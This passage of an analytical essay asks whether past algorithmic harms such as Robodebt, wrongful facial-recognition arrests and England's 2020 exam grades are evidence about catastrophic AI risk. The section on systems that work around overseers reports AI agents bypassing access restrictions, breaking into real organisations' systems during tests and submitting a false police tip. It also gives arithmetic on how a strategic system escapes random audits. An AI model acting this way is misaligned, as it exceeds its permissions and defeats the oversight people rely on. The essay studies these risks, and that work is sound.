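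The record of algorithmic harm supports gradual disempowerment less than it supports Kasirzadeh's hypothesis. Each step towards disempowerment could benefit the people who take it, such as a company that cuts its costs or a ministry that answers letters faster, and the economy might even boom. Evidence about wrongful debts shows how institutions treat people with little leverage, but it does not show that everyone will soon lose their leverage.

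### From a wrongful benefit cut to a failed crisis response

Tracing a single harm makes the accumulative view easier to assess. Suppose a program wrongly cuts people's benefits, and they stop trusting the government and begin to avoid public services. When an epidemic arrives, many of them stay away from clinics and ignore official advice. Some of these links are much better established than others.

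| Link | Standing | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| A program wrongly takes money from many people | Documented by courts and public inquiries | Already tested |
| The victims lose trust in government | Plausible, but an inference from the cases | Surveys of victims and of similar families whom the program left alone |
| They avoid other public services | Conjecture | Records of clinic visits before and after the false demand |
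| Low trust weakens the response to an epidemic | Argued by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen from experience with COVID-19 | Comparisons of places that differ in trust but are otherwise alike |
| The weaker response turns a crisis into a catastrophe | Conjecture | Epidemic models, with realistic numbers of people who stay away |

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that quarantine, mask-wearing and mass vaccination all depend on public trust in political systems. However, they focus on misinformation, not on people who distrust the government because it took their money. These people might behave differently from those who were misinformed, since someone who has fought a tax office for years may still trust the family doctor.

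Even if every link in the chain holds, too few people may be affected to cause a catastrophe. Robodebt notices went to hundreds of thousands of people in a country of about 25 million, or around 2% of the population. If half of them later refused a vaccine they would otherwise have taken, national uptake would fall by about one percentage point. That could matter in a neighbourhood where many victims live close together, but it would not turn an epidemic into a catastrophe. Distrust would have to spread well beyond the victims, perhaps through news coverage, or many institutions would have to make similar mistakes at about the same time. Both are possible, and the second becomes more likely as more offices adopt the same kinds of AI, but each needs its own evidence.

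### Protest, law and political reaction

In all these scenarios things get steadily worse and few people manage to stop it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks this makes them unlikely. He argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues count the feedback that reinforces harm but leave out the negative feedback that checks it. People notice the harm, decide who is to blame and organise. In the early nineteenth century, English textile workers smashed power looms and farm labourers smashed threshing machines. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike partly to win rules on the use of AI. Countries also differ in their laws and politics, so a slide that continues in one may stop in another. In the arithmetic above, this means that *r* is not fixed, on Jedlička's view, because people act to bring it down as the damage mounts.

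The criticism is fair about what these papers emphasize but overstated as an account of what they say. Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries and expects trouble when negative feedback can no longer contain the damage. Kulveit and colleagues argue that protest may lose its force once a state can predict and suppress unrest with AI. Bales concedes that dramatic accidents might lead to careful regulation. The scenarios include no account of when such correction would succeed, and Jedlička does not supply one either. His example of the machine-breakers shows that people resist, but he acknowledges that their direct impact was often short-lived.

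Harmful algorithmic decisions can be corrected very quickly. When school exams were cancelled in 2020 because of the pandemic, England's exam regulator set final grades with a statistical model based on each school's past results and teachers' rankings of their pupils. Results came out on 13 August, and nearly 40% of A-level grades were lower than the teachers' assessments. Students protested outside the education ministry, and members of the governing party complained. Four days later, on 17 August, the government abandoned the model's grades and gave students their teachers' assessments instead.

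This supports Jedlička, but the circumstances were unusually favourable. Hundreds of thousands of students got their results on the same morning and could compare them with what their teachers had expected. Their families came from every social class, including the ones politicians worry about most. Robodebt's victims received their notices separately and had much less influence, and it took years to end the scheme. Negative feedback seems weakest where the people harmed are few, scattered or poor.

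That creates a problem for the accumulative view. The harms most likely to go uncorrected fall on people with little power and are often too small in scale to weaken a whole society, while harms large enough to do so are the most likely to cause an uproar. The best answer is that an uproar is sometimes not enough to correct a harm. Jedlička himself mentions fossil fuels, whose effect on the climate became clear only after whole economies had come to depend on them. He also warns against survivorship bias, since only the societies that survived can look back on their narrow escapes. If AI becomes as hard to remove as oil and coal before its combined effects are visible, people could understand the harm, object to it in large numbers and still take decades to bring it under control.

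## The view that the definition of catastrophe leaves some people out

The accumulative view treats each family that loses its savings to a false debt as a small step towards a catastrophe. Some critics of the AI safety community, most of whom study deployed AI systems, object that for the family, the catastrophe has already happened. They think people who reserve the word "catastrophic" for threats to everyone are deciding, perhaps without noticing, whose suffering counts.

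The criticism combines three claims: that present harm is already catastrophic, that talk of human extinction diverts attention from it, and that AI safety researchers use methods that cannot detect harm to people. Writers often conflate these claims, but a person can accept one and reject the others. Wrongful arrests could be catastrophic for the people arrested even if talk of extinction diverted no attention from them, and such talk could also divert attention from harms that are fairly mild.

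### Is present harm already catastrophic?

Joy Buolamwini, the computer scientist who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, calls people "excoded" when AI systems harm them. In the interview *‘Unmasking AI’ and the Fight for Algorithmic Justice* (Syed, 2023), she gives the example of Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police arrested after facial recognition software misidentified her. Woodruff was eight months pregnant and had contractions in a holding cell. Three years earlier, the same department had wrongly arrested Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters.

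Buolamwini (2023), in *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, writes that "AI systems can kill us slowly." She borrows the idea of structural violence from the sociologist Johan Galtung, who used it for the ways institutions hurt people by keeping them from meeting basic needs. A clinical algorithm may rule someone out for an organ transplant, or a tenant-screening program may cause a family to lose its home. Such decisions can shorten lives without any violent event.

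Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, asks who gets to call a threat existential. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton said on CNN that the concerns of Timnit Gebru, a researcher Google had fired after a dispute over a paper on AI's harms, were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Whittaker replied in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’* that these harms were not existential *to him*. She argues in a Slate passage, reproduced in Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, that waiting for a threat to everyone means waiting until the most privileged are in danger. Margaret Mitchell, former head of Google's AI ethics team, told Fortune (2023) that it was "a privilege" for Hinton to skip over present discrimination and worry about something further off.

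Silva and her co-author Serena Oduro ground this objection in the work of Sylvia Wynter, who argues that modern Western thought treats one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, as representative of humanity in general. If so, a threat to people like him looks like a threat to humanity, while a threat to Black people looks like a problem for one group. Silva and Oduro conclude that the line between "catastrophe" and "bias" depends on who suffers the harm, not on how severe it is.

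Numerical definitions of catastrophe do leave people out in some cases. Chin gives several million deaths as one example of catastrophic scale. The 1994 genocide in Rwanda would fall short of that, though it killed at least half a million people, including most of the country's Tutsi. A definition could include such events by also counting the share of a community that is destroyed. Even then, the four main harm cases would probably not qualify, though they were terrible for some families. Slow deaths are easier to include, since a death toll can cover decades. But someone would have to estimate how many deaths automated decisions cause, and neither Buolamwini nor Whittaker offers a figure.

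A defender of the usual definition can also say that it picks out events that call for different precautions because they are so large that society may be unable to recover or learn from them. On this view, the definition doesn't measure moral importance, so someone can accept it and still think that Woodruff's arrest was an outrage. The critics would answer that labels influence where money and attention go, and that problems labeled "bias" don't get international summits.

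Calling Robodebt a catastrophe might make governments try harder to prevent a similar failure, but investigators can learn the same things from it about controlling automated systems whatever it is called.

### Does talk of extinction divert attention?

Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and the linguist Emily Bender make the diversion claim most bluntly. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, they argue that AI companies promote imaginary dangers that distract regulators from real ones, such as wage theft by management software and discrimination in housing. They describe as toothless the voluntary commitments on AI risk that AI executives made when they met President Biden in the summer of 2023. Buolamwini likewise warns that putting hypothetical harms first shifts resources and legislative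 attention. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that dismissed "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" as unconstructive.

Whether this attention is misplaced depends partly on how likely a catastrophe is. If the danger is real, attention to it is no more a diversion than attention to pandemics. Hanna and Bender think it is a fantasy, partly because they see language models as giant Magic 8 Balls that can't reason. That comparison has become less convincing. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) makes a more durable argument. It accepts that the chance of a rogue AI may be rising, but argues that a "rogue human" with AI's help could do similar harm much sooner, and that focusing on autonomous machines might make such dangers, which are more likely, worse.

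*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 members of the public, most of them American and the rest British. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Depending on the study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much impact they would have.

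The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants thought more likely than extinction whichever headlines they had read. The one result that suggested diversion came from the second study, where people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after correction for multiple testing (p = 0.051), and it did not recur in the larger third study. In the first study, the same kind of headline made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harm.

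These experiments are good evidence against a simple version of the claim, in which people who read about extinction stop caring about bias. They are weaker evidence about the version that critics mostly have in mind, for several reasons:

- **Length of exposure.** Participants read five headlines, while the critics are worried about years of coverage. By 2024, when the experiments took place, the control group had probably come across plenty of extinction talk too.
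- **Who was studied.** Members of the public do not write laws or award research grants. Legislators and funders might react differently.
- **What the ratings can show.** A participant can give both risks nine out of ten, but a ministry cannot spend the same million twice.

In the University of Zurich announcement of the finding, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does not *automatically* come at the expense of present problems.

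Drawing on their research, campaigners Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about existential risk have not produced lasting mobilisation, and that concern about AI rises when messages focus on closer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. If they are right, people who want action on extinction have a practical reason to talk about present harms as well.

The evidence on legislation is much thinner. Buolamwini told Syed in late 2023 that people's eyes used to glaze over when she mentioned algorithmic discrimination, but that AI governance had become a top priority. She praised a US executive order from that year for including protection against such discrimination. The best-known public warnings about extinction came the same year, so the two concerns may have risen together. Silva and Oduro instead see a shift from public harms to catastrophic risks,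 and cite the frontier AI laws that California and New York adopted in 2025 as part of it. But a law about one risk does not show that legislators neglected another. A better test would be whether legislatures that took up catastrophic risk did less about discrimination afterwards than similar legislatures that did not take it up.

### What safety researchers study and measure

The claim about methods has the most supporting data. Silva and Oduro collected papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten leading conferences, four on machine learning, three on language processing and three on ethics and society. They used language models to classify the 69,290 papers that had usable abstracts.

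The first model read each title and abstract and assigned the paper to AI safety, AI ethics, reliability or general machine learning. It classified borderline papers as safety or ethics. A second model, with more detailed instructions, then removed papers in which safety or ethics was only a minor topic. This left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers, and the model recorded what methods each paper used, whether its abstract mentioned harm to people and how it treated race.

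Safety grew from 34 papers in 2020, or 0.5% of those accepted, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. In that last year it overtook ethics, which had 1,213. The kinds of evidence in the two fields are very different:

| Share of papers | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract mentions harm to people or social groups | 11% | 78% |
| Uses automated metrics | 94% | 69% |
| Uses data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
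| Studies a deployed system | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Only 8 of the 2,182 safety abstracts mention race, 6 of them only as an attribute in a dataset. None names Black communities. Across both fields, 254 papers focus on race, and only 3 of them describe the racial harm in safety terms. Several papers found that safety measures, such as hate-speech filters or alignment training, hurt speakers of African American English, but even these papers presented the harm as a matter of ethics.

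Some of the contrast follows from the definitions. Silva and Oduro define ethics as research on harm that AI does to people and groups, so one would expect most ethics papers to mention such harm. Their definition of safety covers misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk in highly capable systems. They do not count catastrophic risk alone as harm to people, so an abstract that warned of human extinction and mentioned no other harm would be classified as not mentioning harm to people.

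The count of safety papers on race has the same problem, because the model was instructed to class most work on social bias in language models as ethics. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that the instructions partly determine how race research is classified. They rely on three other measures, but one of them, how often safety papers mention race, still depends on which papers the model classed as safety. The finding about vocabulary is stronger because the model coded the wording of all 254 race-focused papers separately from their class. The finding about where these papers appeared is also stronger. The three ethics conferences published 55% of them but only 2.5% of all the papers in the study.

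The figures on methods are also more reliable, and they matter for catastrophic risk as well as discrimination. Automated tests can only detect failures that somebody thought to include. In her interview with Syed, Buolamwini describes a Canadian company that trained software to detect early signs of Alzheimer's disease from speech. The company had used recordings of native English speakers, and the software wrongly classified some French speakers as having the disease. Somebody discovered the mistake by testing the software on French speakers. Less than 1% of safety papers study deployed systems, so these papers also provide little evidence about the missed-detection and blocked-correction links of a threat model, which depend on staff as well as software.

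### How reliable are the labels?

Language models classified the papers, so Silva and Oduro checked the labels in several ways. They had a second model, from a different developer, classify samples of the same papers. It agreed with the original labels 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics, and 85% of the time on whether an abstract mentioned harm to people. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, with 0 meaning chance level and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It was 0.89 for keeping a paper and 0.70 for harm to people, but only 0.46 for whether the safety or ethics concern was more than a side note. The totals for each field are therefore less certain than the findings about harm.

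One of the two authors also judged all 131 disagreements between the models on the most important labels, and sided with the original labels 73% of the time overall and 86% of the time on questions about race. This check misses papers that both models labeled incorrectly, and a second person might have judged differently.

The study's reliance on abstracts is another limitation, because a paper may discuss race only in its body. The study also leaves out journals, workshops, preprints and company reports. This omission probably affects the results for safety more than those for ethics, since much of the safety community developed outside universities and AI companies publish many of their evaluations themselves.

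That may help explain the study's most surprising result, that only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers (1.3%) fall into the categories closest to catastrophic risk. Of these, 14 are about scheming and deception, 11 about testing for dangerous capabilities, 2 about controlling AI systems that may be working against their users, and 1 about biological risk. Nearly three-quarters of safety papers are about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or training models to behave as intended. Many researchers do this work to prevent a catastrophe, so 28 undercounts the research that might help. Still, the figure makes it hard to argue that studies of extinction have crowded research on discrimination out of the leading conferences.

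Ethics research grew alongside safety research, from 318 papers in 2020 (4.6% of accepted papers) to 1,213 in 2025 (6.0%). It might have grown faster if safety had been less fashionable, but the data contain no direct evidence that safety diverted work from ethics.

### How separate are the two communities?

Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of collaborations in AI safety and ethics research stay within one field. They used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and classified authors by the keywords in their work. If the same people worked in both fields, the narrow methods of one would matter less, because researchers would bring evidence from the other.

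The overall share of collaborations that stay within one field, 83.1%, is higher than the share for either safety researchers (73.5%) or ethics researchers (68.2%). The three numbers fit together exactly if the calculation excludes every collaboration involving an author with a mixed record. For every 100 collaborations between a safety author and an ethics author, the two separate percentages imply about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 out of 591 stay within one field. But 51% of the authors in the network have a mixed record, so the result seems to describe a strong divide only among the specialists who make up the other half. If these specialists had chosen partners at random, about 50% of their collaborations would have stayed within one field.

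Roytburg and Miller also argue that the links between the fields are fragile because they depend on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of the concentration arises because a few people in any such network have a great many co-authors.

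Similarly, a chain of five or fewer co-authorships links 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when labels are assigned at random. That gap is real, but pairs of ethics researchers are linked even less often, at 15.0%. Co-authorship data also leave out people who read and use each other's work without writing together.

The two studies define safety differently. Silva and Oduro matched 4,317 papers across the two datasets. They gave the same label to 81% of the papers Roytburg and Miller classed as ethics, but to only 27% of those classed as safety. Roytburg and Miller count general work on making models robust as safety, while Silva and Oduro count it as reliability. Claims about what "the safety field" ignores therefore depend heavily on who counts as part of it.

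### Discrimination in companies' safety frameworks

The narrow definition shapes frontier safety frameworks, the documents in which developers of the most capable models set out which dangers they will test for and what they will do if a model crosses a threshold. Silva and Oduro report that the frameworks mostly cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most contain no threshold for discrimination. If a company whose framework lacks one found that its model systematically disadvantaged Black housing applicants, the framework would not require it to act.

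Silva and Oduro name two exceptions. The chipmaker NVIDIA covers "unlawful discrimination at scale", which leads to a mandatory review by an independent AI ethics committee. Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, includes harm from ordinary, non-malicious use, such as discriminatory outcomes.

Companies could defend the omission by arguing that these frameworks cover abilities that models may acquire later, whereas much simpler software already discriminates. Ordinary product testing and anti-discrimination law may be better suited to preventing discrimination. That division of labour is reasonable if the law works, but Buolamwini doubts that it does. She told Syed that most discussions of AI governance leave out redress, meaning what happens to people whom a system has already harmed.

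NVIDIA's rule suggests that a framework can respond to the scale of a harm as well as to a model's abilities. A developer might promise, for example, to stop selling a model for tenant screening if it wrongly rejected Black applicants at more than 1.5 times the rate for white applicants. But landlords would hold the records of who applied and what happened to them, so the developer might never learn that its model had exceeded that threshold. The framework would also need a way to collect evidence from customers and from the people they reject.

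### Does it matter where the idea came from?

Some critics trace the safety community's priorities to its intellectual history. According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres set out to explain how artificial general intelligence (AGI) became a dominant goal in AI. Their 2024 paper links the goal to overlapping movements whose initials form TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human abilities, and longtermists give great weight to the interests of future generations.

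Gebru and Torres connect these movements to eugenics, the attempt to "improve" humanity by controlling who has children. As Silva and Oduro summarise the argument, the movements adopted eugenicists' ideas about IQ and the ranking of human intelligence. They also promise a technological paradise and warn of an apocalypse, and fear of the apocalypse encourages some believers to try to build AGI first. Silva and Oduro infer that the neglect of anti-Black racism in safety research is not accidental.

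An idea's origin does not settle whether it is true. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistics of correlation and regression, which researchers now use to show racial discrimination. Similarly, an AI system could escape human control even if the first people to worry about it had repellent views. Finding out whether it could happen requires looking at how such systems behave.

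History can still be a reason to check a community's assumptions. If its founders thought some lives mattered less than others, their definition of catastrophe might reflect this, and later researchers might use it without noticing. But Silva and Oduro's figures cannot show that this is why safety papers rarely mention race. Safety researchers might think ethics researchers have the subject covered, or their experiments might involve no people. Ethics researchers seldom name Black communities either, doing so in only 77 of the 4,226 ethics abstracts.

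The label "TESCREAL" may also be too broad to explain much. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, says it covers a loosely connected group of beliefs and questions whether it is informative. People who share some of these beliefs can reject others, and many people who worry about advanced AI may hold none of them. Someone with no interest in distant generations or enhanced humans can still fear that advanced AI might kill people alive today.

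## The view that advanced AI fails in ways these cases cannot show

Someone who fears that advanced AI might kill people can agree that Porcha Woodruff's arrest was an outrage and still doubt that we can learn anything from it about that danger. On this view, advanced AI brings something new that matters far more than any mechanism it shares with debt notices and risk scores. Defenders of the view cite five differences: the stakes are higher, a capable system can work around its overseers, the harm comes from the system's skill rather than its crudeness, nobody can undo the damage, and the victims include powerful people. Each difference supports a separate argument, and some are much better than others.

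### Higher stakes

If humans went extinct, no one would be left to have any other concern. This reasoning underlies Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 ranking of AI threats, which put bias well below the replacement of humans by digital intelligence. Critch and Krueger (2020) argue similarly in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* that humanity could enjoy none of AI's benefits if it died out.

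Even a small chance of human extinction matters greatly, because a 1% chance of killing 8 billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives. In a 2016 survey cited by Critch and Krueger, machine-learning researchers gave a median probability of 5% that machines able to outperform human workers at every task would lead to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction.

Such figures are guesses, because there is no track record to base them on. Critch and Krueger could base their estimate for natural disasters on one, since nature has not wiped out humanity in the past 100 centuries. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of an event at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* trials without it, so the chance for the next century is 1/102, or just under 1%. For advanced AI, *n* is 0 and the rule gives 1/2, which reflects only the lack of evidence.

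The argument from stakes is about priorities, though, and doesn't affect whether past harms are evidence about advanced AI. Even if extinction would be a million times worse than Robodebt, that is no reason to expect an office supervising an AI agent to be more careful than one supervising debt software. High stakes also make modest evidence more valuable. If lessons from the harm cases cut the chance of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point, that would save 800,000 lives in expectation. The same researchers might achieve more by studying AI models directly, but public inquiries have already done most of the expensive work on the harm cases.

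High stakes do change how much the comparison has to prove. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes severe harm from extinction. People live far apart and in very different circumstances, and some would probably adapt even to an unprecedented disaster. An argument that AI could cause extinction must therefore explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail, with separate evidence for each. Cases from welfare, policing and lending bear at most on the early steps, where a fault goes unnoticed or nobody stops it, and offer no evidence on whether people would survive and adapt.

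### Systems that work around their overseers

A benefits formula has no aims, and if it needs a database that is closed, the program returns an error and stops. An AI agent with a task to finish may look for another way in. Sienicki and Sienicki explain that an agent need not be hostile to do this. Extra resources, continued operation and freedom of action can help with many tasks, so a system may seek them to complete its task. They add that this does not mean every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention.

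A system that acts strategically can evade checks that would catch ordinary errors. Suppose auditors examine 5% of decisions at random. If a program makes 100 wrong decisions, the chance that the audit misses all of them is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. A system that can do its damage with a single action escapes the same audit 95% of the time. If it can also predict which decisions the auditors will examine, it can escape every time.

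Evidence that models work around restrictions grew quickly in 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions by the company's Claude models on real websites and servers, including some that belong to US government agencies. In some cases a model got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given (Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. However, the company gave neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they occurred, so outsiders cannot tell how common the behaviour is (Rijo, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4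 Claude workarounds*, 2026).

More serious incidents had come to light earlier. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models online. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the AI model hosting company Hugging Face's systems. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), that incident combined three conditions that researchers had long warned about: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it.

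There may be many more such incidents. The Loss of Control Observatory recorded more than 300 reports in July 2026, almost double the number in June (The News International, *AI loss of control incidents hit record high*, 2026). Reports also become more frequent when more people use agents or the press takes an interest, so the true increase in incidents may be smaller.

These incidents do not show the deliberate deception that worries people most. In the four break-ins, Anthropic found that the models kept to their assigned exercises, never tried to conceal evidence and in some cases tried to stop. Concealment has mainly turned up in simulations, such as case studies on Anthropic's alignment blog in which agents altered records or hid a change to a program. The UN panel warns that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do, but it does not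 predict a severe loss of control. In a 2025 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models of that summer, now more than a year old, posed no significant risk of autonomous actions that would contribute to a later catastrophe.

One incident in Anthropic's October report involved no workaround. On 18 July 2026, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected webpages. On a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, it submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the site gave no description. Its instructions forbade logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam and never reached an investigator. The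 police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, and they called the delay "unacceptable".

The false tip is poor evidence of strategy, because the model made something up and its instructions had a gap. It is better evidence of missed detection, which the harm cases also involve. In the larger incidents, a novel kind of system did the damage, but familiar kinds of carelessness by organisations made it possible. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) traces the open internet connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner, and the UN panel's immediate lesson from the OpenAI incident is that people overlooked basic security practices.

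The harm record also includes strategic behavior by people. Officials who wanted to keep the Robodebt scheme misled an overseer about it, though the formula itself had no aims. Investigators could later question those officials and read their emails. Investigating an AI agent differs mainly in the volume of material. After the break-ins, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. A person spending one minute on each of those would need about 85 working years.

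Anthropic therefore relied on one AI system to check the conduct of others. An earlier search, also by an AI agent, had missed a set of transcripts, including one that contained the fourth break-in. Welfare and policing cases provide no evidence about how well such a review would work if the models under review, or the reviewer itself, were trying to hide something. The argument from strategy is right on this point, and only experiments with AI systems can provide that evidence.

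### Harm from skill instead of crudeness

The systems in the harm cases did damage because they worked poorly. If Detroit's software had distinguished Woodruff from the woman the police were looking for, they would not have arrested her. The systems that people fear would be capable enough to do damage that current software can't, for example by finding a flaw in a power company's software that its own engineers had missed. Technical progress should therefore reduce harm from errors and increase harm from capability. If so, past harm from crude software could be a misleading guide to future harm from advanced AI.

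But a more capable system can make an ordinary welfare scandal worse. If a ministry trained software to predict which claimants would pay a disputed debt without appealing, better predictions would help it collect more money from people who owe nothing. Crude software can explain why a program sends out a wrong bill, but not why an office keeps demanding the money after people complain, and that problem would remain if the software improved.

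The incidents of 2026 do not fit the contrast either, because they combined skill with poor judgement. A model that breaks into a real company after mistaking it for part of an exercise is skilled at hacking but poor at recognising its situation. Fortune (2026) reported that one of Anthropic's internal research models scanned roughly 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the system was not part of the exercise, and a model better at recognising this might have stopped sooner.

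However, better judgement would not have prevented everything. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, while acknowledging a greater possibility of real harm.

Sienicki and Sienicki have a way of writing down the relationship between skill and control. They define a capability–control gap:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

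Here C_AI is what AI systems can do that has serious consequences, and C_control is the capacity of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt those systems. Neither has an agreed scale, so the subtraction is only shorthand, but it helps show that the argument about competence concerns C_AI alone. The harm cases involved such simple software that they provide little evidence about high values of C_AI, but they are evidence about C_control, which was too low even for that software.

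Institutions might have built up more capacity by the time they use advanced AI. Sienicki and Sienicki also note that a widening gap does not prove that control is inadequate, since safeguards may have some margin. The safeguards in the harm cases had no such margin. AI can also be dangerous before it surpasses people at everything. Critch and Krueger think AI could conceivably cause human extinction without ever reaching human-level intelligence, so there may be no sharp line between the crude systems of the past and the capable ones people fear.

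The argument from competence is stronger when applied to remedies. More accurate software would have prevented many wrongful debts and arrests, but the same improvement could make a misaligned agent more dangerous, because the agent would pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

### Damage that nobody can undo

Governments and courts eventually stopped the benefits schemes, and many victims got some compensation. Institutions could learn by trial and error because they survived their mistakes, but if an AI system caused human extinction, nobody would be left to investigate what went wrong.

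Survivorship bias is another problem. People who learn only from recoverable failures may form habits that work only for those failures, such as waiting for complaints before checking a system.

The argument applies only to existential risks, not to all catastrophic ones. Societies recovered from the influenza pandemic of 1918. An AI disaster on that scale would be horrifying, but people could still learn from it and from smaller failures before it.

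Damage can also take time to become irreversible, and people can prevent this if they notice and stop the failure soon enough. In a benefits scandal, society has practically unlimited time to do so, though a family that loses its home does not. With advanced AI, the time available could be months or days. The speed of the human response would then be critical, and the record of algorithmic harm provides evidence of that speed. England's government abandoned its algorithmic exam grades after four days, while Australia's took years to end Robodebt.

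AI companies have also supplied a few figures on such delays. The Philadelphia police learned of the false tip after 81 days. Anthropic found the fourth break-in in August 2026, about seven months after it happened. If either failure had become permanent within a month, the discovery would have come too late. These incidents were minor or nobody had felt their effects, and a dramatic failure would presumably attract attention faster. Still, the delays are a reason to doubt that institutions will notice failures quickly just because the technology is new.

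Whether people can reverse a failure also depends on what powers and resources they have kept. A government that switches off its debt software can have staff do the calculations again. Sienicki and Sienicki consider reasons to doubt that a simple off switch would be enough, including the spread of AI across many systems and people's dependence on it. They also consider gradual disempowerment, and note that a transfer of authority need not be permanent, because people may keep the right to decide, the means to replace the system and institutions able to revise the arrangement.

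Whether a failure can be reversed depends partly on decisions managers make beforehand, such as whether to keep trained staff and a manual procedure. Harm cases can show how managers make those decisions when budgets are tight, but not what happens if an AI system resists being replaced, because no benefits program has done that.

### Victims with power

In the four main cases, the people harmed had little power to make anyone stop. A global catastrophe would also kill ministers, company directors and their children, so those in charge would have strong reason to prevent it and might take much more care than anyone took over welfare claims. England's exam grades offer some support for this view, since the government gave way quickly when the harm reached families of every class.

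But harm may reach marginalized people first, and reach powerful people only when it is too late to stop. Suppose a health service uses AI agents to order medicines, starting with prisons and clinics in poor districts. The agents have learned to keep recorded shortages low by cancelling orders that are hard to fill. Patients complain, but officials blame local managers. By the time private hospitals run short, the same agents manage most of the country's supply and the old purchasing staff have gone. Powerful people had a reason to act throughout, but the early warnings went to people whose complaints carried little weight. This reply works only for failures that build up or give some warning, because a sudden catastrophe might strike everyone at once.

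Even powerful people who see the danger may do too little about it. Critch and Krueger quote an argument that extinction risks are market failures, because an individual gets no perceptible benefit from paying to reduce them. If delaying a new model would cost a company $1 billion and cut the chance of a $100 trillion disaster by a hundredth of a percentage point, the delay would be worth $10 billion to the world. But if the company's owners would bear only 1% of the loss, the delay would be worth $100 million to them, so they would have a financial reason to release the model even though the disaster would hurt them too. Laws or agreements between companies could change that incentive.

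How companies behave in practice is less clear. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven AI companies on how well they had prepared for extreme risks by the summer of 2025. The highest grade was a D, and five companies got an F, according to Grey and Segerie, who reproduce the results. The institute chose the standards, and other experts might have graded more generously. Companies can also act firmly once they find a problem. According to Rijo, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm its new monitoring tools worked reliably.

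Power, wealth and expertise may get a known fault corrected sooner, but they seem to help less with finding one, which is harder. The Philadelphia police could get a complaint heard as soon as they knew about the false tip, which a welfare recipient usually cannot do, but they had not noticed it themselves. None of the organisations affected by the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July, including a security company, had detected the intrusion before somebody told them.

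The argument does show that nobody should apply a benefits office's rate of neglect unchanged to a system that could kill the people in charge of it. The rate will probably be lower. How much lower depends on whether those people learn of the danger in time and whether they would have to pay for prevention by themselves.

### Fixes that carry over and fixes that mislead

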